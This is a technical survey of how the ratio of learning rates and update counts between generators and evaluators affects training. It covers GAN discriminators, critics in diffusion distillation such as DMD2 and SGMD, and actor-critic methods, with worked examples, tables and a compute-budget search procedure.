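Training takes finite steps, which can make the orbit grow. If both networks update simultaneously, each step near the equilibrium multiplies the size of the orbit by √(1 + κη²/4), where η is the generator's learning rate. At η = 0.1, the orbit grows by about 0.1% per step with equal rates (κ = 1) and by about 12% with κ = 100. If the networks take turns, the orbit neither grows nor shrinks, as long as the steps are not too large.

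Penalizing the discriminator's slope fixes the problem. Adding −ρw²/2 to the discriminator's objective, with ρ > 0, gives it a finite best response that passes smoothly through zero. For small θ this is λ(θ) ≈ θ/(2ρ), so A4 now holds near the equilibrium. The second equation becomes dw/dt = κ(θ/2 − ρw), and both eigenvalues have negative real parts at every ratio. Mescheder and colleagues prove this for equal rates, and the same algebra extends it to unequal ones. In this one-parameter discriminator the penalty is the same as weight decay, which Heusel and colleagues had recommended as a way to satisfy A4. The counterexample therefore does not contradict their theorem, but it shows that A4 does not always hold.

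Mescheder and colleagues argue that this small model is typical of image data, because natural images fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A discriminator can slope steeply in directions that lead off this surface without scoring the real images any worse, and the unpenalized loss does not flatten this slope once the generator is correct. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that if the data and the generator's output instead spread over the whole space, training converges from starting points near the equilibrium. Even then, data that lie close to a thin surface give eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis, and convergence can require impractically small learning rates.

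For full-sized networks, Mescheder and colleagues propose R1, a penalty on the average squared slope of the discriminator at the real images. They prove that training with R1 converges if it starts near an equilibrium, the generator can match the data exactly, and the discriminator can detect any departure from the data. On four two-dimensional test problems, R1 improved only slightly on unpenalized training. On larger image collections, including all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, unpenalized training soon collapsed to a few kinds of output, while training with R1 remained stable.

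WGAN-GP's penalty holds the slope near 1, but the equilibrium needs a slope of 0, so the penalty does not have this effect. WGAN-GP has worked well in practice, but on the Dirac-GAN it fails to converge with a fixed number of discriminator updates. The plain Wasserstein GAN, which limits the slope without a penalty, has a finite best response, but that response jumps from −1 to 1 as θ changes sign. Mescheder and colleagues leave open whether two-timescale training could make it converge.

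Training can still oscillate with newer losses. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) studies the same one-point problem using a loss that compares real and generated samples in pairs. The parameters move exactly as they do in the Dirac-GAN, including the circling, and a gradient penalty again makes training converge locally. An auditor should therefore check whether the discriminator has such a penalty before adjusting the learning rate ratio to stop oscillation.

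### Local Nash and local minmax points

A best response can also exist and still not keep training stable. Take

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy − y²/2

where x, in the role of the generator, minimizes f and y, the evaluator, maximizes it. For a fixed x, the best response is y = 2x. Substituting it gives f = x², so against an evaluator that keeps up, the best choice is x = 0.

With y frozen at 0, f is −x². The generator's score then improves without limit as x moves away from 0 in either direction, while its value against a refitted evaluator worsens at the same rate. The generator is exploiting the frozen evaluator, even though that evaluator was a best response when it was frozen.

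The example shows the difference between two definitions of a solution. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by making a small change while the other does not change. At a local minmax point, also called a local Stackelberg equilibrium, the evaluator cannot gain by making a small change, and the generator cannot gain by making one once the evaluator has responded. The point x = y = 0 is a local minmax point but not a local Nash equilibrium, because the generator can gain by changing x while y stays at 0.

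The distinction affects how to read the result of Heusel and colleagues, whose title states that TTUR converges to a local Nash equilibrium. The quadratic example satisfies A4. For each x, the evaluator settles at 2x, and the generator that faces this best response settles at 0. The proof shows that θ\* is stable when the discriminator responds to each move, which is the minmax property. Showing that it is also stable against a fixed discriminator would need a further argument. For GANs, the weaker property is arguably the right one, since the original theory measures the generator against its best-responding discriminator. However, the solution may be stable only while the discriminator keeps responding.

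The rate ratio κ determines whether it moves fast enough. With very small steps, and time again measured by the generator's learning rate, the pair follows

dx/dt = 2x − 2y

dy/dt = κ(2x − y)

The sum of the two eigenvalues is 2 − κ and their product is 2κ. The product is always positive, so the pair converges exactly when the sum is negative, which requires κ > 2.

| Rate ratio κ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
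|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 ± 1.32i | Spirals outwards |
| 2 | ± 2i | Circles |
| 4 | −1 ± 2.65i | Spirals inwards |
| 12 | −4 and −6 | Converges without rotating |
| 100 | −2.1 and −95.9 | Converges without rotating, but more slowly |

At κ = 1 the generator moves too fast for the evaluator to correct it, as also happens, more directly, when the evaluator is frozen. Raising κ beyond about 12 slows the approach to the solution. The evaluator is then so close to its best response that x shrinks at the rate of 2 that a perfect evaluator would give, whereas at κ = 12 the evaluator's moderate lag happens to speed up convergence.

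Finite steps raise the threshold a little. If x and y update simultaneously and x has learning rate η, then for ratios κ between 2 and about 11.7 the pair converges only if η is below (κ − 2)/(2κ). This limit is 0.25 at κ = 4 but only 0.024 at κ = 2.1. A run just above the threshold can therefore diverge at one learning rate and converge at a lower one with the same ratio.

### How large a ratio is enough

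In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019), Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan study which points attract gradient descent-ascent, in which x follows its gradient down and y follows its gradient up, as the ratio goes to infinity. Let p be the curvature of f in x, q its curvature in y, and m the cross term, which measures how much a change in one variable alters the slope in the other. As the ratio grows, one eigenvalue comes to depend only on q, and the other only on p − m²/q. The point is stable if q is negative, so that y is at a local maximum, and p − m²/q is positive, so that x is at a local minimum once y has responded. These conditions define a strict local minmax point. A strict local Nash equilibrium requires p itself to be positive. In the quadratic example, p = −2, q = −1 and m = 2, so p − m²/q = 2 and only the minmax conditions hold.

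In the limit, the stable points are therefore the local minmax points, except possibly where the curvature in y is zero, as it is for the discriminator at the equilibrium of the unpenalized Dirac-GAN.

In practice, the ratio of learning rates has to be finite. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) proves that a sufficiently regular point where both gradients vanish is stable at every ratio above some finite threshold for that point if and only if it is a strict local minmax point. Strict local Nash equilibria are stable at every ratio. The result also covers noisy gradients, but it is local, so it does not show whether a run will get close to such a point.

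A sufficiently fast evaluator also removes bad resting places. Fiez and Ratliff prove that any stable point which is not a strict local minmax point becomes unstable above some finite ratio. A second quadratic shows what such a point looks like:

f(x, y) = 3x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2

Here y should maximize f, but for a fixed x the function curves upwards in y, so when x = 0, y = 0 is the worst nearby choice. With equal learning rates, the pair still converges smoothly to x = y = 0, because x reacts fast enough to cancel every move y makes. If y's learning rate is more than 3 times x's, the point becomes unstable and y moves away from it. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't prove that the evaluator has reached its best response, because a generator that moves too quickly may be keeping it at a minimum of its own objective.

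Fiez and Ratliff give an explicit method for computing the threshold, but it uses the curvatures at the solution, which are unknown before training. With one variable per player and p negative, the ratio must exceed |p|/|q|. The first quadratic has a threshold of 2, but if its evaluator had a curvature of 0.01 instead of 1, the threshold would be 200. As in the lag calculation, the problem comes from flat directions in the evaluator's loss, which here raise the threshold. Because the threshold depends on curvature, a ratio that works for one architecture may fail for another, or for the same one after a change in regularization.

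Stability is also a weaker requirement than accuracy, so a run's learning-rate ratio can be safely above the stability threshold but well below what is needed to keep lag below noise. The stability threshold is fixed for a given solution, while the bound of Lamouri and colleagues implies that the ratio needed for accuracy grows as the learning rates fall.

Fiez and Ratliff prove that, under common assumptions, including that the generator can match the data, a GAN with a gradient penalty converges locally at any positive ratio, so the threshold disappears. The ratio then affects only the speed of convergence, and its effect depends on the strength of the penalty. The table shows this for the penalized Dirac-GAN. It gives the rate at which the slowest disturbance dies away, first for raising the ratio by speeding up the discriminator and then for raising it by slowing down the generator. The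 network whose learning rate does not change has learning rate 1, and larger values in the table mean faster convergence.

| Penalty ρ | How the ratio rises | κ = 1 | κ = 10 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Faster discriminator | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | Slower generator | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | Faster discriminator | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Slower generator | 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.0025 |

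With a weak penalty, a faster discriminator damps the oscillation and speeds up convergence a hundredfold. Slowing the generator to reach the same ratios reduces the rotation but does not speed up convergence. With a strong penalty there is no oscillation to damp, so a higher ratio only delays convergence, and the delay is large if the generator is slowed. An auditor therefore needs to know which of the two rates changed, and a schedule that records only the ratio omits this. These figures assume small steps. A discriminator with a hundred times the learning rate may become unstable and will be noisier.

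Fiez and Ratliff found a similar trade-off in image generators. They trained GANs with a gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and report that separating the timescales can improve both FID and stability. The best ratio depended on the penalty, and the gains came from tuning the ratio, the penalty and the weight averaging together. Their experiments are closer to the theory than the DCGAN runs, because the penalty gives the discriminator a best response to track and the ratio varies in the direction the proof assumes. The results support choosing the ratio and the penalty jointly, and searching again for the ratio whenever the penalty changes.

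## Choosing how many evaluator updates to make per generator update

Updating a discriminator several times per generator update can also keep it close to its best response. Extra updates on fresh data reduce lag without the added noise of a higher learning rate, but they require more computation. They help only if lag is causing the evaluator's poor signal and the generator can learn from a well-fitted evaluator.

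### Why a better discriminator can stop the generator learning

Goodfellow and colleagues made one discriminator step per generator step (k = 1) because it required the least computation. They warned that a generator trained for too long against an unchanged discriminator can map many noise inputs to the same image. In this failure, now called mode collapse, the generator exploits an outdated discriminator.

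With the original GAN loss, raising k can shrink the gradient that the generator learns from. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained an image generator for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. Each time, they froze it and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generator's images already looked good. After 4,000 discriminator updates, the generator's gradient under the original loss had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

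Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation is that real and generated images each lie on thin surfaces in pixel space. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a large area, so a perfect discriminator exists, and it is flat almost everywhere on both. They prove that if a discriminator's outputs and slopes are within ε of the perfect one's, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M bounds how much the generated images change with the generator's parameters. The gradient therefore vanishes as ε goes to zero.

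As a one-dimensional example, let all real data sit at x = 0 and all generated data at x = 1, and let the discriminator be D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(a(x − 1/2))). Training keeps raising the steepness a, because a steeper curve always separates the two points better. The table gives the size of the gradient at x = 1, which pulls the generated point towards the real one.

| Steepness a | Original loss: minimize log(1 − D) | Alternative loss: maximize log D | Wasserstein critic |
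|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.46 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.00091 | 20 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.00000008 | 40 | 1 |

Under the original loss, a well-trained discriminator gives the generator very little gradient. The alternative loss avoids this, but the generator's gradient then grows with a, so it depends on how long the discriminator has trained. Arjovsky and Bottou report that under this loss, too, the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves, and that training becomes very unstable.

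The last column comes from a different loss. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) replaced the discriminator with a network that outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, which they call a critic although no reinforcement learning is involved. Training raises the critic's average score on real data minus its average score on generated data, under a limit on its slope. When that limit is 1, the largest possible difference equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, the best critic is −x, whose slope has magnitude 1 however long the critic trains.

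The distance itself also behaves better. If the real data lie on a vertical line and the generated data on a parallel line at distance θ, the Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks as the lines approach each other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN minimizes against a perfect discriminator, is log 2 at every θ except 0, so it doesn't indicate which way to move. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that one can and should train the critic to optimality. They add that this makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse is a response to a fixed evaluator.

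### What five critic steps achieve

Arjovsky and colleagues used five critic updates per generator update in all their experiments, each with a new batch of 64 real and 64 generated images. Five updates are too few to train the critic to optimality. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) argues that full convergence is rarely achievable, because it would require a very powerful network, and undesirable, because the critic would overfit the training images. Weight clipping, the original method of limiting the critic's slope, slows convergence further. It restricts every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, and Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that with a wider range the weights can take a long time to reach their limits.

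*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) proves that alternating training with equal learning rates and a fixed update ratio cannot keep the discriminator optimal. It also argues that the number of steps needed to get close to the optimum should rise during training.

The published WGAN code varied the ratio during training. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017), which follows that code closely, describes 100 critic updates per generator step for the first 25 generator steps and once every 500 steps after that, and five otherwise. An auditor who reads only "5" in a configuration file would miss these bursts. In the one-number model with b = 0.1, a burst of 100 updates removes almost all the lag, but the lag returns to 93% of its usual level after five more generator steps. The later bursts therefore do little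 for directions that the critic follows quickly. The initial bursts matter more because the critic starts untrained.

### Distribution matching distillation

High update ratios are now used mainly to speed up diffusion models, which are slow because they generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. Distribution matching distillation (DMD) trains a student that needs only one or a few steps, using a pretrained diffusion model as a frozen teacher.

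The method uses scores. The score of a distribution at a point x is the gradient of its log-density, ∇ log p(x), which points in the direction in which the density increases fastest. A denoiser gives an estimate of the score. If x_t = αx₀ + σε is a clean image x₀ mixed with random noise ε, and D(x_t) is the denoiser's estimate of the clean image, the score at x_t is approximately (αD(x_t) − x_t)/σ².

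The teacher supplies the score of the distribution to be matched. The score of the student's own distribution is unknown, so a second diffusion model, the "fake score" network or critic, learns it during training. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The student turns random noise into an image x₀.
2. The program adds fresh noise to x₀, which gives x_t.
3. The teacher and the critic each estimate the clean image from x_t. Call their estimates x_real and x_fake.
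4. The student's parameters change so that x₀ moves in the direction x_real − x_fake, which is proportional to the difference between the two scores.
5. The critic trains to recover x₀ from x_t, and so learns to denoise the student's current images.

The teacher's score alone would push every image towards the most probable ones. Subtracting the student's score also pushes images away from those the student already produces too often. Vanishing gradients and overfitting, two problems with a well-trained GAN discriminator, are less of a concern here. The added noise spreads both distributions over the whole space, so the difference between their scores does not vanish when clean images barely overlap. The critic trains only on the student's output, which is unlimited, so it has no finite dataset to overfit.

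Lag is still a problem, as a model with one number per network shows. Suppose the teacher's images have an average brightness of 0, the student's have m, and the critic's estimate of m is p. If the brightness values are normally distributed with the same variance s², the teacher's score is −x/s² and the critic's is (p − x)/s². The teacher's score minus the critic's is −p/s², so the student corrects its brightness based on the critic's estimate p. When m reaches 0, a lagging p still reflects the earlier error, and the student overshoots.

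Let κ be the speed at which the critic closes its gap to the student, divided by the speed at which the student would approach the teacher if the critic were always up to date. With very small steps and suitable units of time, dm/dt = −p and dp/dt = κ(m − p), where m is the student's error and p is the critic's estimate of it. If the student starts with an error of 1 and a fully fitted critic, its error overshoots to −2.4 at κ = 0.1 and to −0.3 at κ = 1, but does not overshoot when κ ≥ 4. The swings eventually die out in this model, but noise from small batches could keep restarting them.

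### What DMD2 found

The original DMD avoided such instability with a regression loss, which tied the student's output for a given noise input to the image that the teacher produced from the same noise. This required a large set of teacher samples. For the text-to-image model SDXL, *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (DMD2) puts the cost at about 700 GPU-days for 12 million prompts, more than four times its own total training cost. DMD2 removed the regression loss and used more critic updates instead. Its results for one-step generation of 64 × 64 ImageNet images were:

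| Loss | Critic updates per student update | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching and regression | 1 | 2.62 |
| Distribution matching | 1 | 3.48 |
| Distribution matching | 5 | 2.61 |
| Distribution matching and GAN | 5 | 1.51 |
| GAN | 1 | 2.56 |
| GAN | 5 | 2.52 |

Without the regression loss and with one critic update per generator update, the average brightness of the images rose and fell periodically, much as in the one-number example. Five critic updates stopped this and brought the FID back to its earlier level. Only the ratio changed between those two runs, which is good evidence that a lagging critic caused both the oscillation and the worse FID.

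For the pure GAN loss, making five discriminator updates per student update made almost no difference. Evidently, either lag was not limiting the discriminator, or the extra updates did not improve it in a way that benefited the student. A ratio that works for one evaluator is therefore no guide to the right ratio for another, even with the same images and student.

DMD2 also compared ratios of 1, 5 and 10. Ten updates made training very stable but considerably slower, and five gave the best balance. Five updates at the normal learning rate also worked better than one update at five times the rate, as the lag-against-noise calculation predicts. DMD2 recommends the smallest ratio that keeps simple image statistics such as brightness stable, which was five for SDXL and ten for the earlier Stable Diffusion 1.5.

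### When the critic is too small

More frequent critic updates cannot correct errors that remain after the critic has caught up with the generator. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation*, separated these errors from those caused by lag by varying the critic's size as well as its update schedule. They pretrained one family of diffusion models on ImageNet at seven sizes, from S (33 million parameters) to H (951 million), and used them as teachers, critics and students. For each combination in their main grid, they tried nine pairs of learning rates and kept the best.

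The first experiment fixed a one-step student and its critic at size S and enlarged only the teacher. FID improved from 34.0 with an S teacher to 28.5 with a medium one, then worsened to 40.2 with XL, the second-largest size. With the H teacher, training collapsed and the FID was 247. When the critic grew along with the teacher, FID improved at every size and reached 21.4 with H for both. Enlarging only the critic had little effect.

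In the grid, training collapsed, meaning an FID of 100 or more under all nine pairs of learning rates, only when the critic was smaller than its teacher. Students that generate in four steps avoided most but not all of these collapses.

Some failures took a long time to appear. A size-B student (130 million parameters) trained with an XL teacher and a B critic reached an FID of 18.6, but its FID then rose to 21.9 by 100,000 updates and 41.8 by 200,000. By then, the student produced nearly the same image every time for a given class. With an XL critic, the FID was still improving at 200,000 updates, when it was 13.5.

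Wu and colleagues then tried to rescue small critics by reducing their lag:

- **More updates.** Five updates of a student-sized critic per student update sped up early training and prevented the collapse of a B student with the second-largest-but-one teacher, L. In all three settings they tested, however, the FID levelled off above that of an XL critic updated once.
- **A higher learning rate.** With an H teacher and an S critic, a critic rate 16 times the default prevented collapse and gave an FID of 52.5. The matched H critic gave 21.4, and even an S teacher with an S critic gave 34.0.
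- **A head start.** They froze the student and trained the S critic alone for 10,000 or 40,000 updates before starting normal training. The run with the H teacher collapsed anyway.

The first two results show that lag contributes to the collapses but cannot be the whole explanation. Making the critic faster prevented some of them, but quality stayed well below the quality reached with a larger critic. The failed head start rules out a poor initial fit as the sole cause, but it doesn't rule out lag later in the run.

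A further experiment suggests that the critic's architecture matters. Wu and colleagues built a critic from the frozen XL teacher and trained only low-rank adapters, small additions to its weight matrices. The smallest version had 0.74 million trainable parameters and gave a B student an FID of 13.8, compared with 18.6 for a fully trained B critic with 130.5 million. A fully trained XL critic reached 11.6. A shortage of trainable parameters therefore does not explain the B critic's worse result. The critic also does not need the teacher's exact weights, because two separately pretrained H models worked equally well in either role.

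Wu and colleagues leave open why a small critic fails under a large teacher. A possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the student settles when the critic's fitted score matches the teacher's. A critic at least as capable as the teacher can represent the teacher's score, so a match is possible. A smaller critic generally cannot, so the two scores differ whatever the student produces, and the student keeps changing in response. Two distillation methods that train the student on fixed targets from the teacher, without a learned critic, did not collapse under large teachers, which also suggests that the critic is involved.

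The critic can also lack information. A four-step student produces blurry images at its first step and sharp ones at its last, but the usual critic learns a single score for the mixture. When Wu and colleagues gave the critic the step that produced each image as an input, FID fell from 13.9 to 11.8 with a B teacher and critic, and from 8.1 to 6.9 with an XL teacher and critic. Extra updates could not have removed this error, because even a perfectly fitted critic would have learned the score of the mixture.

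Using a larger critic need not take much more compute than updating a smaller one more often. Wu and colleagues list operation counts for each model, which allow a rough comparison if each extra critic update uses newly generated images. For a B student with an XL teacher, one student update takes about 1,230 billion operations per image with five updates of a B critic, and about 1,270 billion with one update of an XL critic. For an S student the gap is wider, with about 480 billion operations for five updates of an S critic and 1,180 billion for the larger critic. The larger critic also takes far more memory, which the adapters largely avoid.

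### Learning rates that contradict the simple picture

The same experiments add evidence that the ratio of learning rates does not measure timescale separation. With one critic update per student update, Wu and colleagues got better results when the student's learning rate was eight times the critic's than when the rates were equal. For a B student, teacher and critic, raising the student's rate from 0.000001 to 0.000008 lowered the FID from 30.8 to 19.1. With five critic updates, roughly equal rates worked best.

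The table applies the speed ratio used earlier for TTUR, which here is the product of the two columns before it.

| Setting in Wu and colleagues | Critic updates | Critic rate ÷ student rate | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, default | 1 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| ImageNet, small critic at 16 times the default rate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ImageNet, five updates | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Text-to-image, FLUX.2 and SDXL | 5 | 1 | 5 |
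| Text-to-video, Wan2.1 | 5 | 1/5 | 1 |

On ImageNet, the speed ratios of the two tuned recipes differ by a factor of 40. The default recipe produced the best matched runs, though it should have failed if the speed ratio measured how well the critic tracks the student. The critic starts as a pretrained denoiser and may need only small changes to track the student, while the student has to learn to do in one step what its starting network did in many. Part of the gain from a faster student may also come from the student making more progress than in the runs with equal rates, which had the same number of updates.

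The one-number model doesn't explain why the best balance between the critic's and student's learning rates shifts with the update ratio. For a target moving at v = 0.1σ, the model's best critic step falls from b = 0.28 with one update to about 0.10 with five, because extra updates leave less lag for a high rate to remove. Wu and colleagues, however, found that extra updates favour a higher critic rate relative to the student's. The model holds the student's speed fixed and leaves out the student's response to the critic's errors, so it can't replace tuning the rates again at each ratio.

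Like TTUR's own experiments, these results are compatible with a critic that keeps up despite its lower rate, but only measuring its lag directly could confirm this.

### Making a single update enough

Extra critic updates require a lot of compute for video models, because generating each training sample takes several passes through a very large network. *SGMD* (Wu, Gong et al., 2026) reduces the number of critic updates per student update from five to one by changing what the student does when the critic is behind.

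Their generator loss is half the squared distance between x_fake and x_real, weighted by the noise level. Its gradient reaches the student through the critic, because x_fake depends on the noisy image and therefore on x₀. They block the gradient through the teacher because letting it through made training extremely unstable. If the critic and the teacher both gave exact scores, this loss would push the student in a direction consistent with ordinary DMD.

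Lag changes the net effect of an iteration. The student's update is meant to move x_fake towards x_real. The critic then trains on the student's output, which moves x_fake again, towards x₀. The sum of the two movements generally does not point towards x_real, which Wu, Gong and colleagues describe as tracking lag bending the update. The unintended movement is larger when x_fake is further from x₀.

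SGMD adds a correction based on this gap, r = x₀ − x_fake, with a weight λ:

Generator: minimize the distance loss − (λ/2)‖r‖²

Critic: minimize (λ/2)‖r‖²

In both formulas the program treats the x₀ inside r as a constant. The critic's term is the usual denoising loss and pulls x_fake towards x₀. The generator's term pulls x₀ towards x_fake, as long as x_fake moves in roughly the same direction as x₀. It does this even though it appears to widen the gap, because its gradient reaches x₀ only through x_fake. Both updates then narrow the gap, and the generator's does so by moving the student back towards what the critic already models.

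In a simplified analysis, each iteration multiplies the gap by 1 − ηλ, where η is the critic's learning rate, and adds the student's latest movement. This is the one-number model with b = ηλ. A small λ leaves a large gap, while a large λ makes the student move further per step, so the critic updates toward a more outdated target. A middle value also worked best in the experiments. The total score on VBench, a video benchmark, was 81.9 at λ = 0.05, 83.0 at 0.1 and 79.5 at 0.5, where the videos stayed blurry. The analysis probably explains only part of this, because the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam that largely cancels a constant factor on a network's whole loss. λ would therefore act mainly through the generator.

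In the main comparison, each method distilled a 14-billion-parameter video model into a four-step student over 300 training iterations. FVD is the video counterpart of FID, and here it measures the distance between the student's videos and the teacher's.

| Method | Critic updates | FVD (lower is better) | Motion intensity (teacher: 9.41) | VBench quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2, without its GAN loss | 5 | 115.1 | 4.51 | 85.05 |
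| SGMD's distance loss without the correction | 5 | 126.7 | 8.18 | 82.98 |
| SGMD | 1 | 100.3 | 9.29 | 84.77 |

Human raters preferred SGMD overall in 65% of comparisons and DMD2 in 13%, mainly because SGMD had better motion. On visual quality, 74% were ties. The greater motion comes largely from the distance loss, which produced it even without the correction. The correction raised quality while the number of critic updates per generator update fell from five to one.

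The threefold speedup is an estimate of time per iteration. Wu, Gong and colleagues count 5 seconds for a forward pass, 15 for a short backward pass and 30 for a long one that goes through the critic. An SGMD iteration needs about 6.5 forward passes and one backward pass of each kind, or 77.5 seconds. The DMD2 baseline needs 33 forward and six short backward passes, or 255 seconds. By the same count, DMD2 with a single critic update would take 85 seconds. Nearly all the saving comes from dropping four critic updates, and SGMD is valuable because it makes a single update workable. The comparison doesn't include a DMD2 run with one update, which would show how much the correction is needed at this scale.

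Another approach is to make each critic update more informative. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty when the critic's estimates of the clean image disagree between neighbouring noise levels, since a perfectly fitted critic's estimates would agree. In the paper's ablation, the penalty raised PickScore, a learned measure of human preference, from 22.0 to 23.6. PickScore was also one of the rewards used to train the students, so the gain is weaker evidence of better images than a gain on an independent measure would be. It also does not show directly that the critic tracked the student more closely.

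### Choosing the ratio under a compute budget

Let a generator update take C_G units of compute and an evaluator update take C_E, including the generation of new samples. One cycle with k evaluator updates then takes C_G + kC_E. Raising the ratio from k to k′ is worth the extra compute only if each generator update then makes at least (C_G + k′C_E)/(C_G + kC_E) times as much progress.

For the DMD2 baseline in the SGMD experiments, each student or evaluator update takes about 42.5 seconds. A day of training therefore allows about 1,016 student updates at k = 1, 339 at k = 5 and 185 at k = 10. To break even, raising k from 1 to 5 must make each student update three times as effective, and raising it from 5 to 10 must make each one another 1.8 times as effective. The first increase is easily worthwhile if training diverges at k = 1. The second is much harder to justify once training is stable,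 which fits DMD2's finding that ten updates were too slow.

A practical search could go as follows:

1. **Check the loss.** With an unpenalized GAN discriminator, record the size of the gradient that reaches the generator as k rises. If it collapses or grows without limit, change the loss or add a slope penalty before spending more on the discriminator.
2. **Run short pilots at k = 1, 2, 5 and 10 with the same compute.** Comparing them after the same number of generator updates would hide the cost of the larger ratios. Give every evaluator update a fresh batch.
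3. **Retune both learning rates at each ratio.** Include pairs in which the generator has the higher rate. A pilot that keeps the rates from k = 1 can make a good ratio look bad.
4. **Keep other averages comparable.** Many image generators are evaluated with averaged weights. In the experiments of Wu, Wang and colleagues, the program updated this average at every training iteration, so going to five critic updates shortened its memory from about 10,000 student updates to 2,000. They searched over the averaging rate again to keep the comparison fair.
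5. **Take the smallest stable ratio.** Brightness and similar statistics are cheap to record and reveal swings early. Among the stable ratios, choose by a quality measure that played no part in training.
6. **Find out whether lag remains.** Freeze the generator at a checkpoint and continue training a copy of the evaluator, measuring its loss on held-out samples. A clear improvement means that the evaluator was behind, so a higher ratio or a slower generator may help. If the loss barely moves but quality is poor, a larger or better-informed evaluator is a more promising use of the budget.
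7. **Confirm the choice in a long run.** The B student with an XL teacher and a B critic had passed its best FID by 100,000 updates and more than doubled it by 200,000, so a short pilot would have approved a schedule that later failed.

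## Making the critic faster than the actor, and delaying policy updates

Actor-critic schedules usually slow the actor's learning so that the critic can keep up. Convergence proofs support this for simple critics, and experiments with TD3 support it less consistently for deep networks. The proofs and experiments concern very different algorithms, so neither settles how long to delay the actor's updates.

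### The two-timescale argument

Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) proposed actor-critic algorithms with a fast critic and a slow actor. Their 2003 paper, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, gives the full proof. The program follows one continuing run of the environment and updates both networks at every step n, using step size b(n) for the critic and a(n) for the actor. Both step sizes have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, as in TTUR. The sum of (a(n)/b(n))^p must also be finite for some p > 0.

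This last condition is slightly stricter than TTUR's requirement that the ratio goes to zero. Step sizes of 1/n^0.6 for the critic and 1/n for the actor satisfy both, because their ratio is 1/n^0.4 and the cubes of that ratio have a finite sum. A ratio of 1/log n satisfies only TTUR's requirement, because it goes to zero but no power of it has a finite sum.

With the first pair of step sizes, the actor's steps between n = 10,000 and n = 11,000 add up to 0.095 and the critic's to 3.9. A critic whose error decays at a rate of 1 per unit of step size removes 98% of an old error over those steps, while the actor moves by about a tenth of its gradient. Between steps 1,000,000 and 1,100,000, the actor's steps again add up to 0.095, but the critic's add up to 24. The actor is therefore almost still while the critic catches up, so the actor's updates use a critic that has almost converged. Konda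 and Tsitsiklis prove that the critic's tracking error goes to zero.

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) applies a version of Borkar's theorem, which also underlies the TTUR proof, to actor-critic training. This version requires the critic to have a unique best response to each actor. The samples may come from a single trajectory, where neighbouring states resemble each other, as long as the resulting noise averages out over time.

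### What the critic must be able to represent

A fast critic helps little if it cannot represent the information needed to update the actor. Konda and Tsitsiklis use a linear critic, which is a weighted sum of features. They show that the policy gradient depends on the action values only through their average products with the actor's score functions, which are the derivatives of the log-probability of an action with respect to the actor's parameters. The critic therefore doesn't have to learn the whole value function, as long as its features can reproduce the score functions.

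The critic's features can give the actor the wrong gradient even when the critic has no tracking error. Suppose action A earns a reward of 1 and action B earns 2. The actor has one parameter, the log-odds of A, and p is the probability of A. The true gradient is −p(1 − p), which makes A less likely. If the critic's only feature is the score function, which is 1 − p for A and −p for B, its best weight is −1, A's reward minus B's, and it gives exactly the right gradient. If its only feature is instead 1 for A and 0 for B, its best weight is 1, so it values A at 1 and B at 0, and the actor's gradient becomes +p(1 − p). The actor then moves towards the worse action, and no update schedule can correct this because the critic is already at its best weight.

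The proof also requires that every action keep a positive probability in every state, that the environment settle into a steady pattern of state visits under every policy, and that the data come from the current policy. The algorithm shrinks the actor's step when the critic's weights are large, because a critic with very large values could otherwise make the actor move fast despite its small step size.

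The conclusion depends on how the critic learns. With a critic that uses complete returns, the gradient will, with probability 1, repeatedly come arbitrarily close to zero, though it may move away from zero in between. With a bootstrapping critic, the gradient repeatedly falls below any chosen level ε only if λ is close enough to 1, where λ controls how much the critic relies on observed rewards.

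In *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Panda and Bhatnagar (2026) bound the actor's error at all times after some step n₀, with high probability. One term of the bound shrinks only as n₀^(−1/4), so halving it requires an n₀ sixteen times larger. They also assume that average reward is a strongly concave function of the actor's parameters, which gives it a single peak. Neural policies generally do not satisfy this assumption.

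### Proofs that keep the ratio constant

Practitioners rarely let the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's go to zero. Theorists call an algorithm "single-timescale" if this ratio stays constant or both step sizes shrink at the same rate. The step sizes can differ, so an algorithm whose critic has a hundred times the actor's learning rate is still single-timescale if that factor never changes.

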